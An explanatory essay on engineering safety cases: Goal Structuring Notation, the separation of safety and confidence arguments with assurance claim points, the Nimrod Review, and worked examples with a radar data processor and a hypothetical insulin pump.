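# Safety Arguments, Confidence Arguments and Assurance Deficits

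## What a safety case argues, and why confidence is a separate question

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers and operators write safety cases for aircraft, railways, military equipment, petrochemical plants and nuclear sites, and a regulator usually decides whether to accept them. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting this argument into a safety argument, which sets out the hazards and how the system controls them, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Until then, most engineers had combined the two in one structure, and the proposal is hard to understand without knowing what that structure looks like and what tends to go wrong in it.

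Safety cases spread as regulators moved away from fixed rules. In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) give the example of a cliff edge, where a prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high, whereas a goal-based rule requires only that people do not fall over and leaves the means open. Somebody then has to show that the chosen means works, and Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, makes the operator responsible for doing so. Kelly connects the shift to disasters such as the one on the Piper Alpha oil platform, where safety standards existed but the designers and operators had not shown that they had thought about safety systematically.

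The definition includes "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety, and "given use" because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting (Kelly's example is a house-brick). It also requires an "argument", so a document titled "Safety Case" is not a safety case if it lacks one. In Kelly's experience of reviewing safety cases, the argument was the part engineers most often neglected. Many of the cases held hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables but little explanation of how any of it bore on the safety objectives.

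### A small argument, drawn as a diagram

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument so that a reader can see its parts. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the symbols.

Hawkins and colleagues give a small example in GSN. The rectangle at the top contains the claim that the system is acceptably safe to operate. GSN calls such a claim a goal. A parallelogram below it contains a strategy, which describes how the argument breaks that goal into smaller ones, here by arguing over all hazards. The two goals under the strategy are that hazard 1 is mitigated and that hazard 2 is mitigated. A circle under the first goal represents a solution, which refers to evidence about hazard 1. Another strategy supports the second goal through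 further claims about different items of evidence. A context element points to the hazard list to define "all hazards". An oval marked with an A contains the assumption that this list is complete and correct. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

The arrows joining the top goal to the two hazard goals represent the inference that if both hazards are under control, the system is acceptably safe. That inference might be wrong, because there may be a third hazard, or two hazards that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together. The evidence in the circle may also concern an earlier model of the product. The diagram would look the same in any of these cases. The SCSC standard is explicit that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth, and readers have to judge for themselves whether the support is adequate.

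### Risk, truth and confidence

Readers of safety cases easily confuse the risk a system poses, the truth of a claim about it, and how much confidence in the claim is justified. A numerical example helps to distinguish them. *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010), from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), gives an example requirement for a radar data processor: the probability that it misplaces an aircraft by more than 2 but less than 10 nautical miles must be no greater than 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

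Hawkins and colleagues treat risk as expected loss. It depends on the processor's failure rate and on what happens after a failure, such as whether a controller notices and how close the traffic is. The claim that the failure rate stays under the limit is true or false regardless of what anyone knows about it. Confidence is the probability that the claim is true, given what people know. Assurance is justified confidence, and engineers may well be confident without justification.

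Suppose a test team runs the processor and sees no failures. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of a clean run of T hours is e^(−λT). A processor exactly at the limit would have a chance of e^(−0.6), or about 55%, of running for 1,000 hours without failure, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. The CAA's *CAP 670 Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2003) calls for 95% statistical confidence in reliability claims, which means reducing that chance to 5%. This takes T = ln 20 / λ, or roughly 5,000 clean hours. (Statistical confidence describes how demanding the test was, so it is not quite the probability that the claim is true, but it will do here.) The extra 4,000 clean hours give better grounds for believing the claim, but they don't make the processor safer or change whether the claim is true.

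The same arithmetic shows why testing alone cannot support the more ambitious claims. According to Penny and colleagues, testing can convincingly show a mean time between failures of at most about 10⁵ hours. Showing even that with 95% confidence would take some 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on one machine. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe this limit as widely accepted and observe that many software standards appeal to the quality of the development process instead.

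The 5,000 hours justify 95% confidence only if the test was sound, and more hours would not fix a flawed test. Hawkins and colleagues list six possible flaws. The test cases may fail to capture the safety requirement, or may exercise too little of the software. The oracle, which decides whether an output is correct, may be faulty and pass bad outputs. The testers may not follow the procedure, or may by mistake test a different version from the one that will enter service. Something may corrupt the results between collection and analysis. Testing the wrong version is a realistic risk. The CAA warns that it is not uncommon for off-the-shelf equipment with identical part numbers to contain different software.

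These are all facts about the testing. A faulty oracle removes a reason to think that a radar processor rarely misplaces aircraft, but it does not change how often the processor does so. The 95% figure does not reflect the fault.

### Where engineers used to put such doubts

A safety case therefore needs to explain why its evidence should be believed, and engineers were including such explanations well before 2011. In the typical safety case report that Kelly describes, two sections near the end do this, one on the safety management system and one justifying the development process. He calls these process arguments and notes that engineers generally regard them as weaker than arguments about the product, but useful for building confidence alongside a "direct" argument. Process played a much larger role under software standards. According to *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid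 and Kelly, developers showed that software was fit for use mainly by citing the standard they had followed, with evidence such as test results as support.

Both habits are weak because they describe good practice in general without linking it to specific claims or evidence. It is reassuring that a company manages its software versions carefully, but the reader needs to know which test result would be unreliable if it did not. Later work at York, which Hawkins and colleagues drew on, tied process arguments to specific claims in the case, because a lapse in process can undermine product evidence that looks very strong.

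The CAA, the air traffic regulator, had addressed the problem by dividing evidence into two kinds in SW01, the part of CAP 670 that deals with software. Direct evidence comes from an activity or software behaviour that relates directly to the claim. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is "both credible and soundly based". The CAA uses the wrong-version problem as an example. The claim is that the test specifications, scripts and results apply to a known version of the source code. The direct evidence is that all of this material carries unique numbers, controlled by a configuration management system that reviewers have checked. The backing evidence is an audit of the numbers and the reviews, and the track record of the management system.

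SW01 requires fifteen items of backing for testing in general, and most of Hawkins and colleagues' six failures appear among them in some form. The developer must show that the test criteria interpret the safety requirement correctly, that the cases cover the range of inputs adequately, that the testers followed the procedure, and that the tools did not corrupt the results. Developers of less critical software must identify any differences between the test and operational environments and assess their effect, while developers of the most critical software must test on a configuration identical to the operational one.

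SW01 also explicitly links risk and confidence, though the two are distinct. Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked at the CAA, write that the confidence a regulator requires in a claim varies with the risk attached to it, including the consequences if the claim proves wrong.

SW01 combines direct and backing evidence into one argument for each claim, rather than giving the backing its own argument. It also calls for developers to justify their choice of sub-claims, which concerns the inference as well as the evidence, but it does not put that justification in a separate argument either. In 2010, more than seven years after SW01 came out, the CAA reported that air traffic service providers agreed with its principles but were still unclear how to satisfy it.

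### What goes wrong in a single argument

Hawkins and colleagues' complaint is about this mixing. Go back to the small GSN example and suppose that its author, under "hazard 1 is mitigated", adds a claim that the testing team was well qualified. Nobody would call it irrelevant. But if it turned out to be false, hazard 1 might be perfectly well mitigated all the same, so the claim does not support its parent in the way that a claim about a pressure valve would. Once one such item is in, it is hard to say what should stay out. The working test for admission, they write, tends to be "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?", and nearly everything passes it. They list seven difficulties that follow:

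1. The argument becomes large and unwieldy, because it holds too much information.
2. Engineers prepare both the safety material and the confidence material poorly, since gaps and bad structure in either are harder to spot.
3. Necessary elements go missing, because the need for them gets lost in the volume.
4. The argument turns indirect and unfocused, and the link between its elements and risk often disappears.
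5. Authors put in unnecessary material "just in case", without explaining its relevance.
6. The argument becomes difficult to build, and its authors easily overlook weaknesses that are not evident.
7. Reviewers struggle with the size and the lack of focus.

The items overlap a good deal. The first, fifth and seventh are all complaints about bulk, which wastes money and patience. The third and sixth are more serious, since an omission or weakness that nobody notices can let a false claim go unchallenged. Hawkins and colleagues present the list as a description of current practice, but offer no survey or count of safety cases to show how common each difficulty is. Their only outside support is a sentence noting that *The Nimrod Review* had highlighted many of the problems with safety cases in practice.

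*The Nimrod Review* (2009) reported the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry into the loss of an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230. In September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The fire started when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the London Review of Books). In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that 40% of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the fatal one. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire broke out. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base did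 not help write it, and very few of them knew it existed.

Some of Haddon-Cave's twelve criticisms of military safety cases closely match the seven difficulties. He found safety cases too long and repetitive, obscure in their language, and prone to give trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. He also found that auditors looked at the process and not the substance, which is very close to accepting material about confidence in place of material about safety. But much of his list concerns who writes a safety case and whether anyone uses it. He criticised routine outsourcing to consultants, the lack of input from operators, and documents left unused on shelves. Dividing the argument better would not fix these problems. In the case of XV230, the misplaced confidence seems to have come from a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because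 it had flown for thirty years, and not from a muddled argument.

The review changed British practice. In *Nimrod Review*, a press statement from December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. MAA's *MASSC*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on air system safety cases, still uses the Nimrod case to teach common pitfalls. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be succinct and "document-lite", and renamed "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would not assume the safety they were meant to examine. He was also wary of GSN, having seen drawings that were yards long. Hawkins and colleagues propose adding a second argument, linked to the first at marked points that they call assurance claim points. They report that, in their preliminary experience, the arguments were clearer and the core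 safety argument was smaller, but they give no figure for the combined size of the two arguments.

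## Assurance claim points and the two-layer structure

Hawkins and colleagues first restrict a safety argument to elements that have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. Every goal must therefore be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties. Artefacts, their term for test reports, design documents and other products of development, may appear only as solutions (the circles that refer to evidence) or as context.

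For a pressure tank with a relief valve, the claim that the valve opens well below the tank's bursting pressure satisfies the rule, because it describes part of the system and an explosion would be more likely if the claim were false. The claims that the testing team was well qualified and that the test report is accurate both fail, because they describe the testers and the report. The report itself may still appear in a circle under the claim about the valve. A reviewer can usually apply the rule by checking what each goal is about.

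Even so, authors can easily break the rule. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' own illustrations, a goal is that stress testing of a component demonstrates that it can tolerate the defined operating forces. This is a claim about the testing, so under a strict reading of the rule, the goal should be that the component tolerates the forces, with the test results as evidence below it. Whether the tests demonstrate this belongs in the confidence argument.

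Each part of the confidence argument must relate to a particular element of the safety argument, which excludes general "confidence raising" material. An author may cite the testers' qualifications as a reason to trust a specific test result, but if the author cannot say which result, the qualifications belong in neither argument. This rule probably limits bulk as much as the rule for the safety argument does, because without it an author could move all the surplus material from the safety argument to the confidence argument.

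### Three kinds of assertion

A safety argument takes many steps for granted, and Hawkins and colleagues call these steps assertions. An assertion may concern an inference, an item of context or a solution. They mark it with an assurance claim point (ACP), a small black rectangle with a name, drawn on the relevant link. Each ACP leads to a fragment of confidence argument that gives the reasons for believing the assertion. Their two-hazard example, reduced to the parts that matter here, has one ACP of each kind:

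```
        System is acceptably safe to operate
                        |
                        ■ ACP1 (inference)
                        |
            Argument over all hazards ----■---- Hazard list
                  /           \          ACP2
                 /             \       (context)
     Hazard 1 mitigated    Hazard 2 mitigated
             |
             ■ ACP3 (solution)
             |
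     Evidence about hazard 1
```

At ACP1 the author asserts that the two hazard claims, if true, are enough to conclude that the system is acceptably safe. True premises would prove the conclusion in a deductive argument, but safety arguments are mostly inductive, so probably true premises are supposed to show that the conclusion is probably true. A reader may therefore accept both hazard claims and still doubt the conclusion, for instance because the two hazards might interact. Reasons for thinking they do not interact belong at ACP1.

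ACP2 concerns the hazard list. By citing it, the author asserts that it is the right list for this system, application and environment. Hawkins and colleagues call this appropriateness, and give the example of a list of failure modes for a piece of equipment. The list may be correct in general but not suit the conditions in which a particular operator will use the equipment. The hazard list also has to be trustworthy, meaning free from flaws. They compare trustworthiness to the integrity of evidence in law, and note that people often judge it by the process that produced the artefact.

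An unlisted hazard would undermine the inference at ACP1, but doubt about whether any are missing belongs at ACP2, because the strategy argues over "all hazards" and the list defines which hazards those are. If the weakness is at ACP2, the engineers need to re-examine how they identified hazards. If it is at ACP1, they need to work on how the hazards combine.

ACP3 sits between the claim that hazard 1 is mitigated and the evidence for it. It marks the assertion that this evidence is sufficient, which again involves both appropriateness and trustworthiness. For stress tests, appropriateness depends on whether tests of that type can show that a component will tolerate the forces in question, and trustworthiness depends on whether the testers followed the procedure faithfully. Evidence from a perfectly run test would still be insufficient if the test measured the wrong property.

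The version with ACPs omits the assumption that the hazard list is complete and correct. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) explains that the confidence argument at ACP2 makes this assumption unnecessary. This seems to be the clearest gain in the example, because the whole argument depended on that unsupported statement and the ACP requires the author to support it.

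### The overall confidence argument

Hawkins and colleagues assemble the fragments into a single confidence argument that accompanies the safety argument. Its top claim is that there is sufficient confidence in the safety argument. Three legs support this claim, one each for sufficient confidence in all the asserted inferences, the solutions and the context. The fragment at each ACP belongs under one of these legs.

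Even a small case produces several fragments. In the full two-hazard example, two further claims about evidence support the claim that hazard 2 is mitigated. If each of them rests on one item of evidence, the example contains six assertions, made up of two inferences, one context and three solutions. Suppose a reader is 95% confident in each assertion and the doubts are independent. The probability that all six are true is then 0.95⁶, or about 74%. This is only a sketch, because Hawkins and colleagues reason only qualitatively, and one false assertion need not make the system unsafe. But it illustrates why sufficient confidence at each point may not amount to sufficient confidence overall. They compare this to risk, where showing that each hazard poses an acceptable risk does not show that the total risk is acceptable.

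The safety case as a whole can also be stronger than a weak part suggests. Suppose the evidence on hazard 2 is a test that covered too few test cases and an independent analysis of the design. The incomplete coverage is an assurance deficit, a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in an assertion. A reviewer who reads only the fragment about the test sees an unresolved weakness. The author may reasonably reply that the analysis compensates for it. Because this reply concerns how two parts of the safety case relate, Hawkins and colleagues want the author to make it in the overall confidence argument.

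Compensation of this kind fails if both lines of argument have the same deficit. Hawkins and colleagues ask authors to check for shared deficits, which they call common modes of failure, by analogy with a single fault that disables two redundant components. If two items of evidence each have a 5% chance of misleading, and the chances are independent, both mislead 0.25% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that the engineers drew both items from the wrong version of the software, the chance that both mislead rises to about 2.2%, roughly nine times as high. Someone reading either fragment alone would see only a small and apparently tolerable doubt about versions.

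A comprehensive confidence argument would cover every assertion, but Hawkins and colleagues concede that this may not be practical for a large safety argument. In that case, they would give priority to the assertions behind the most significant arguments of risk reduction, and they urge care over what to omit. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group presents selection as normal for any case, not just large ones. It recommends ACPs only for assertions that are critical to the argument, that are unusual, or in which confidence is hard to demonstrate.

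If engineers choose which assertions get an ACP by how unusual they are, they may fail to question a familiar one because everybody makes it. The belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years was one such assertion. A reader who finds a link without an ACP also cannot tell whether the author considered the assertion and judged it obvious, or never noticed it. A short list of the omitted assertions, with a reason for each, would solve this and take little effort, though the working group does not ask for one.

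### What the GSN standard fixed in 2021

ACPs entered the notation's standard ten years after the original paper. The first version of the standard appeared in November 2011, the same year as the paper. Work on revisions stalled in 2014, and the SCSC's new Assurance Case Working Group took over the work in 2017. The group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) formally defined extensions for reusable argument patterns and for arguments split into modules, but none for confidence. *Version 3* (2021) added a confidence argument extension to the normative part of the standard, which defines the notation.

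Under the extension, an author may put the black square on a relationship between two elements, as Hawkins and colleagues did, or on an element itself. An ACP on the link between a claim and a test report concerns whether the report is appropriate evidence for the claim, while an ACP on the circle representing the report concerns whether the report itself is trustworthy. In the 2011 scheme, a single ACP on the link covered both.

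The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) allows only elements that refer to an artefact, such as solutions and context, to carry an ACP of their own. Slides introducing the changes also allowed ACPs on assumptions and justifications (statements of rationale). The standard's narrower wording makes more sense, at least for assumptions, because a claim supported by argument is no longer an assumption.

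Asking the two questions separately increases the number of ACPs. Hawkins and colleagues illustrated their method with a diagram of the safety argument for a hypothetical insulin pump, which had five ACPs at the top. The standard's version has nine, because each of the four context elements now has one ACP on its link and another on the element itself. Three months later, the working group redrew the diagram in its guidance with seven. The group no longer asked separately whether the definition of "adequately safe" was trustworthy, which seems sensible, since it is hard to see what could be wrong with a definition except that it is the wrong one to use.

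The boundary between appropriateness and trustworthiness is not always sharp, either. In the standard's example, a doubt about whether the case cites the correct version of the design document falls under trustworthiness. But an outdated document may accurately describe a different pump from the one the case covers, which would make the doubt one of appropriateness. Authors will have to settle such cases by convention. Raising the doubt matters more than where they record it, and having two marks makes it harder to forget one of the questions.

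#### An inference is indivisible

In the two-hazard example, the claims that hazard 1 and hazard 2 are mitigated support the top goal together, and neither would be enough alone. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group therefore treats the inference as indivisible, however many lines the diagram uses to draw it, so the ACP on that inference, ACP1, covers all of the support for the top goal.

The ACP therefore has to go above the strategy. If an author placed it lower down, on the line from the strategy to "hazard 2 mitigated", a reader might take it to be about either the relevance of hazard 2 or the whole inference. The working group calls this placement ambiguous and tells authors to avoid it. The same reasoning applies when several items of evidence support one goal. A single ACP spans all the links, and its confidence argument has to show that the items are sufficient in combination. Doubts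 about the quality of one item go on that item's own circle.

Because of indivisibility, a reader cannot tell from the safety argument whether one line of argument could make up for a weakness in another. When two strategies support one goal, the standard treats both lines as necessary, but an engineer might see them as a main argument and a backup, either of which would be enough. GSN draws both situations the same way, so the author has to explain in the confidence argument which one applies. If nobody writes the overall part of that argument, the information may not appear anywhere.

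#### Where an ACP leads

Each ACP needs a unique identifier that lets the reader find the corresponding confidence argument. The argument may be a paragraph of accompanying text, a goal in the same diagram or a goal in a separate module. If it is in a separate module, the author adds the module's name in square brackets, as in `ACP1[Confidence]` for a module called Confidence.

The two layers therefore need not be separate diagrams or documents. For a routine assertion, a few sentences of text may be enough. An author who wants full separation can put all the confidence material in its own module, leaving only black squares to mark it in the safety argument. This freedom makes the method easier to adopt, but two cases that both follow the standard may look very different, and a reader can't tell from an ACP alone how thorough the argument behind it is.

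The standard defines the marks and how to read them, and refers readers to the working group's guidance on the nature of confidence arguments. Using ACPs is optional, but any ACP present should have a confidence argument. At least one GSN tool, the open-source gsn2x, implements the extension, and its *Standard support* page lists it as fully supported.

Version 3 also introduced a notation for recording challenges to an argument, but the working group acknowledges that it has not clearly addressed how its new concepts interact, and leaves this to the next version. For example, a reviewer who doubts an inference that already has an ACP could challenge the inference itself in the diagram of the safety argument, or challenge the reasons for believing it in the confidence argument.

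### Risk, confidence and conformance

In its *Assurance Case Guidance* of August 2021, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group extends the two layers to three arguments. It replaces the term "safety argument" with "risk argument" so that the scheme also covers security, availability and other properties. The entry rule is almost the same, requiring everything in the risk argument to have a direct role in the causal chain to a risk. The added conformance argument gives reasons for believing that the system and its developers have met the requirements of a particular standard or regulation.

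This table uses the radar data processor from the CAA's guidance to show how claims would divide among the three. The sample claims do not come from a real case.

| Argument | What belongs in it | Sample claim for the radar processor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Claims about the system, its elements and their properties | The processor misplaces aircraft by 2 to 10 nautical miles no more than 6 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour |
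| Confidence | Reasons for believing specific elements of the risk or conformance argument | The test cases cover the range of inputs adequately |
| Conformance | Reasons for believing that the case meets each requirement of a standard | The developer has supplied the backing evidence that SW01 requires for testing |

The working group holds that conformance alone never makes a compelling argument, but accepts that regulators and customers often require it. A conformance argument must therefore not claim directly that risk has been reduced enough. A risk argument starts from the hazards, whereas a conformance argument starts from the standard's requirements and breaks each one down into parts that evidence can support.

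One might think that a checklist would do for this. The working group replies that the text of a standard often needs interpreting, and gives four situations in which it does:

- The standard sets only high-level goals.
- The standard is deliberately unspecific, and lets developers choose or adapt what they do.
- A developer could meet the letter of a requirement and miss its intent.
- The developer is using the standard outside its intended context, for example in another industry.

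In each case the developer has made a judgement that a ticked box would not show. A written argument lets reviewers check that judgement, and they may find a mistake in it and, as a result, a failure to conform.

The guidance includes an example about DO-178B, a standard for software in commercial aircraft. Part of the argument gives reasons to believe that the software will not raise floating-point exceptions, such as those caused by dividing by zero, while running. This claim is about the software's behavior, so it could equally appear in the risk argument if an exception might lead to a hazard. The working group expects such overlaps and wants authors to refer to the existing argument rather than repeat it. A requirement to achieve a certain risk target would point to the risk argument, while a requirement to use certain development techniques would usually point to the confidence argument.

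A risk argument is about the system, a conformance argument is about a standard, and a confidence argument can attach to either, so the three are not stacked layers. The guidance is slightly inconsistent, first defining the confidence argument as being about the risk argument alone and later allowing it to address conformance too. The wider definition is more useful because a conformance claim also rests on test records and design documents, which can be as flawed or irrelevant there as anywhere else.

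The guidance adds little evidence that three arguments work better than one. Its account of the problems with a single argument repeats, in nearly the same words, the seven difficulties that Hawkins and colleagues listed in 2011. It adds conformance to the list but offers no new data. Its authority comes from the people in industry and universities who wrote it by consensus, and who themselves write, review and assess assurance cases. Contributors to the GSN standard include BAE Systems, Thales and the UK Ministry of Defence. Nobody has to follow the guidance, but it shows that separating the arguments had become recommended practice among a good number of the people who write and review these cases.

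Both documents appear to be current as of 2026. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable model of the notation revised in January 2026, still uses version 3 of the standard. The guidance remains at version 1, in which the working group announced further papers on proportionality and on assurance cases across the supply chain. The proportionality paper would be directly relevant to how many assertions a confidence argument should cover. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Cases Working Group (ACWG)* page still lists proportionality among the topics the group will address.

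## What a confidence argument has to show

An ACP points to the reasons for believing an assertion. Hawkins and colleagues say these reasons should give a sceptical reader grounds for thinking the assertion is probably true, and should explain which doubts remain and why they are tolerable. They present these requirements as argument patterns, one for inferences and another for evidence. The patterns are GSN diagrams with blanks in curly brackets for an author to fill in.

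### The pattern for an inference

In outline, the inference pattern looks like this:

```
Sufficient confidence exists in {asserted inference}
  |
  +-- Credible support exists for its truth
  |
  +-- The author has identified its assurance deficits
  |
  +-- The residual assurance deficits are acceptable
        |
        +-- For each one: {assurance deficit} is acceptable
              |
              +-- At least one of these holds:
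                    - significant counter-evidence is
                      sufficiently unlikely to exist
                    - the safety argument's sensitivity to
                      the deficit is acceptably low
```

If the pressure tank with the relief valve holds steam, it poses two hazards. The tank may burst, or steam may scald someone. The valve addresses the first hazard, while insulation and guards address the second, so the author infers that the tank is acceptably safe. This inference has an obvious weak point, because the valve prevents a burst by releasing steam, which may scald someone.

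To show credible support, the author gives reasons for believing the inference. These usually concern how people did the work, for instance that engineers with experience of steam plant reviewed the hazard analysis. The author breaks each reason down until it rests on a document that any reasonable observer would accept as positive evidence. This requirement is easy to meet, because positive evidence may still be weak, and a single competent review would probably be enough. Hawkins and colleagues also consider such an inference simple to argue for, because arguing hazard by hazard is a widely accepted strategy. But wide acceptance of the strategy is no reason to think that these two hazards do not interact. The confidence argument therefore depends mostly on its claims about deficits.

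The author must show that somebody has looked for the deficits properly. For the tank, this means showing that someone asked how one hazard, or the protection against it, might affect the other. The pattern contains no sub-claims to support this claim. Hawkins and colleagues do not fill it in for their own worked example, and neither does the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group in the version it published ten years later. This is a serious omission because the author has to justify only the deficits that somebody has identified, so a careless search that finds few of them makes the argument easier to write.

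The author then goes through the list. Suppose nobody has analysed where the steam goes when the valve opens. An analysis might show that it rises harmlessly or that it blows across a walkway. The second result would be counter-evidence, which is evidence that tends to show the inference is false. The author may argue that this result is unlikely because the valve discharges through a pipe in the roof. The author may instead argue that the safety argument is insensitive to the deficit because a locked fence keeps people off the walkway while the tank is under pressure. The conclusion would then hold even if the analysis showed steam blowing across the walkway.

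In the diagram, one of these two arguments is enough, but Hawkins and colleagues write in the accompanying text that an author needs to consider both. The stricter reading seems better, because how worrying a deficit is depends on both the chance of bad news and the damage it would do.

Suppose the author estimates a 20% chance that the steam will cross the walkway and, independently, a 10% chance that somebody will be there despite the fence. Neither figure is reassuring by itself, but the chance of both is only 2%. The author could not show that the risk is this low using only one of the two estimates.

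"Sufficiently unlikely" and "acceptably low" still need a threshold, which Hawkins and colleagues base on whether the cost of further work is proportionate to the risk. GSN does not help set this threshold. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes the meaning of GSN's elements as still largely informal.

### The pattern for evidence

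For an item of evidence, the author makes the same three claims about both its trustworthiness and its appropriateness. Each has separate credible support, a separate list of deficits and separate reasons for accepting those deficits.

An item of evidence can easily be trustworthy but not appropriate, or the reverse. Suppose a metal bracket will carry a varying load for years. A laboratory pulls on it with a steadily rising force until it breaks, far above any force it will meet in service. The machine was calibrated, the staff were competent and an auditor checked the records, so the result is trustworthy. But repeated loading can crack metal at forces much lower than the one that breaks it in a single pull, so the test is poor support for a claim about years of use. A second laboratory loads the bracket a million times, which is an appropriate test, but nobody has calibrated its machine,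 so the true force is unknown and the result is untrustworthy.

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) calculates confidence in a claim as p × g, where g is the confidence in the evidence itself and p is the confidence that the evidence supports the claim. If the first laboratory's test has a g of 0.95 and a p of 0.2, confidence in the claim is 0.19. It is also 0.19 for the second laboratory, whose test has a g of 0.2 and a p of 0.95. The engineers need a different test in the first case and a careful repeat of the same test in the second, but they can't tell which from the product alone.

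Hawkins and colleagues keep the two halves separate because it is generally easier to argue that evidence is sound than that it is the right evidence. This is plausible, since calibration certificates and audit records already exist, whereas somebody has to think about metal fatigue to see what is wrong with the first test. Without a separate heading, an author might collect certificates and never address whether the evidence is the right evidence.

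The claim of credible support has almost the same wording in both halves of the pattern. This is a small drafting fault, because an author who copies the wording unchanged will not have stated which kind of support is meant. The author also has to decide what to put in the pattern's blanks for the "attributes of trustworthiness" and the "attributes of appropriateness".

### The insulin pump

The hypothetical insulin pump shows how Hawkins and colleagues expect authors to use the patterns. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The argument covers five hazards to the patient: low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), high blood sugar (hyperglycaemia), electric shock, infection and an allergic reaction to the materials. Five ACPs mark the assertions at this level:

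- Mitigating the credible hazards is enough to make the pump adequately safe.
- The design documentation describes the pump accurately. If it does not, the argument may be about a pump that nobody is using.
- The list of credible hazards is complete and correct.
- The details of patient types and usage environments are accurate.
- The definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use" suit the claim. They might not if, for example, a hospital used the pump in a way that nobody had planned for.

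The first concerns an inference, and the other four concern context. The SCSC standard splits each of those four in two, for a total of nine.

Hawkins and colleagues work through the ACP on the design documentation as an example. They adapt the evidence pattern to an item of context and consider three deficits. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group later revised the example and added a fourth deficit, about an inexperienced engineer.

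| Possible problem | Support offered in 2011 | Support offered in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The software used to write the document corrupted it | No field reports of faults in the word processor; testing and analysis of the pump would expose an error in the document | No reports of significant faults in the modelling tool; manual inspection of the design models |
| The safety case cites the wrong version | None shown | An effective configuration control process |
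| A patient has altered the pump, so the document no longer describes it | Patients are generally responsible and there are no reports of tampering; the pump's own checks would very probably reveal it | Essentially the same |
| The engineer who wrote the document lacked experience | Not considered | Independent review of the document |

In the 2011 example, the word processor and the wrong version are doubts about trustworthiness, and patient tampering is a doubt about appropriateness. In 2021, the working group reclassified the wrong version as a doubt about appropriateness.

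The support for the word processor follows the inference pattern closely. The absence of field reports is meant to show that counter-evidence is unlikely, and the testing is meant to show that the safety argument is insensitive to the deficit. The testing is the stronger of the two, but its value depends on when the corruption happened. For example, a faulty character might change a maximum dose of 10 units to 100. If the engineers had already built the pump to the correct figure, a test would show that the pump and the document differ. But if they built it from the corrupted document, the two would match, and somebody would have to notice that 100 units was a dangerous limit.

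Hawkins and colleagues identify use of the wrong version of a document as an assurance deficit, but don't say how to address it. The working group addresses it with configuration control, and a reviewer can check whether that process covered the document in question.

­

 

A lack of reports about patient tampering is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a patient who alters a pump has no reason to tell the manufacturer. The claim that patients are "generally considered responsible" is an opinion, and the case must also hold for irresponsible patients. The case therefore depends almost entirely on the pump's consistency checks, which are supposed to detect an alteration and raise an alarm. These checks are a reasonable defence against a patient who changes a setting or a part, but a poor one against somebody who changes the software that performs them.

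Hawkins and colleagues also break the hypoglycaemia hazard down one level further, dividing the risk of excess insulin by delivery mode: the steady background dose, the larger dose a patient takes at meals or to correct high blood sugar, and the priming of the pump. They then divide the larger doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Every dose is either commanded or uncommanded, so this last inference needs hardly any defence, and they suggest simply arguing that it is a tautology.

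The difficulty then lies in the definitions. Some pumps accept instructions over Bluetooth, and an attacker might send one. The draft defines a commanded dose as one that the patient requests, so the attacker's dose would count as uncommanded even though the pump received a command. If one team analyses pump errors and another analyses faulty requests, each may assume that the other is covering the attack. Nobody would then have dealt with the hazard, even though the argument is logically valid. A separate ACP on each definition gives a reviewer a place to raise this problem.

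### Judging several items of evidence together

Filling in the blanks for attributes requires knowing what makes evidence good. Menon, Hawkins and McDermid listed seven factors in 2009: replicability, trustworthiness, scope, coverage, independence, reinforcement and user-defined importance. Roughly, evidence is replicable if someone else could repeat the work and get the same result, and its scope is the part of the claim it bears on. Several of the other factors matter only when a claim has more than one item of support. Coverage is how much of the claim the items address together. Items reinforce each other when they support the same part of the claim, and they are independent if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. User-defined importance is the weight an assessor chooses to give one part of the support over another.

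Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, give an example that helps distinguish coverage from reinforcement. The claim is that a system satisfies ten safety requirements, and the support comes from formal verification (a mathematical check of the system) and testing. If the engineers verify and test all ten requirements, the two kinds of support reinforce each other. If they verify requirements 1 to 3 and test 4 to 10, the two together cover the whole claim but do not reinforce each other. If they verify 1 to 4 and test 4 to 10, only requirement 4 has both kinds of support.

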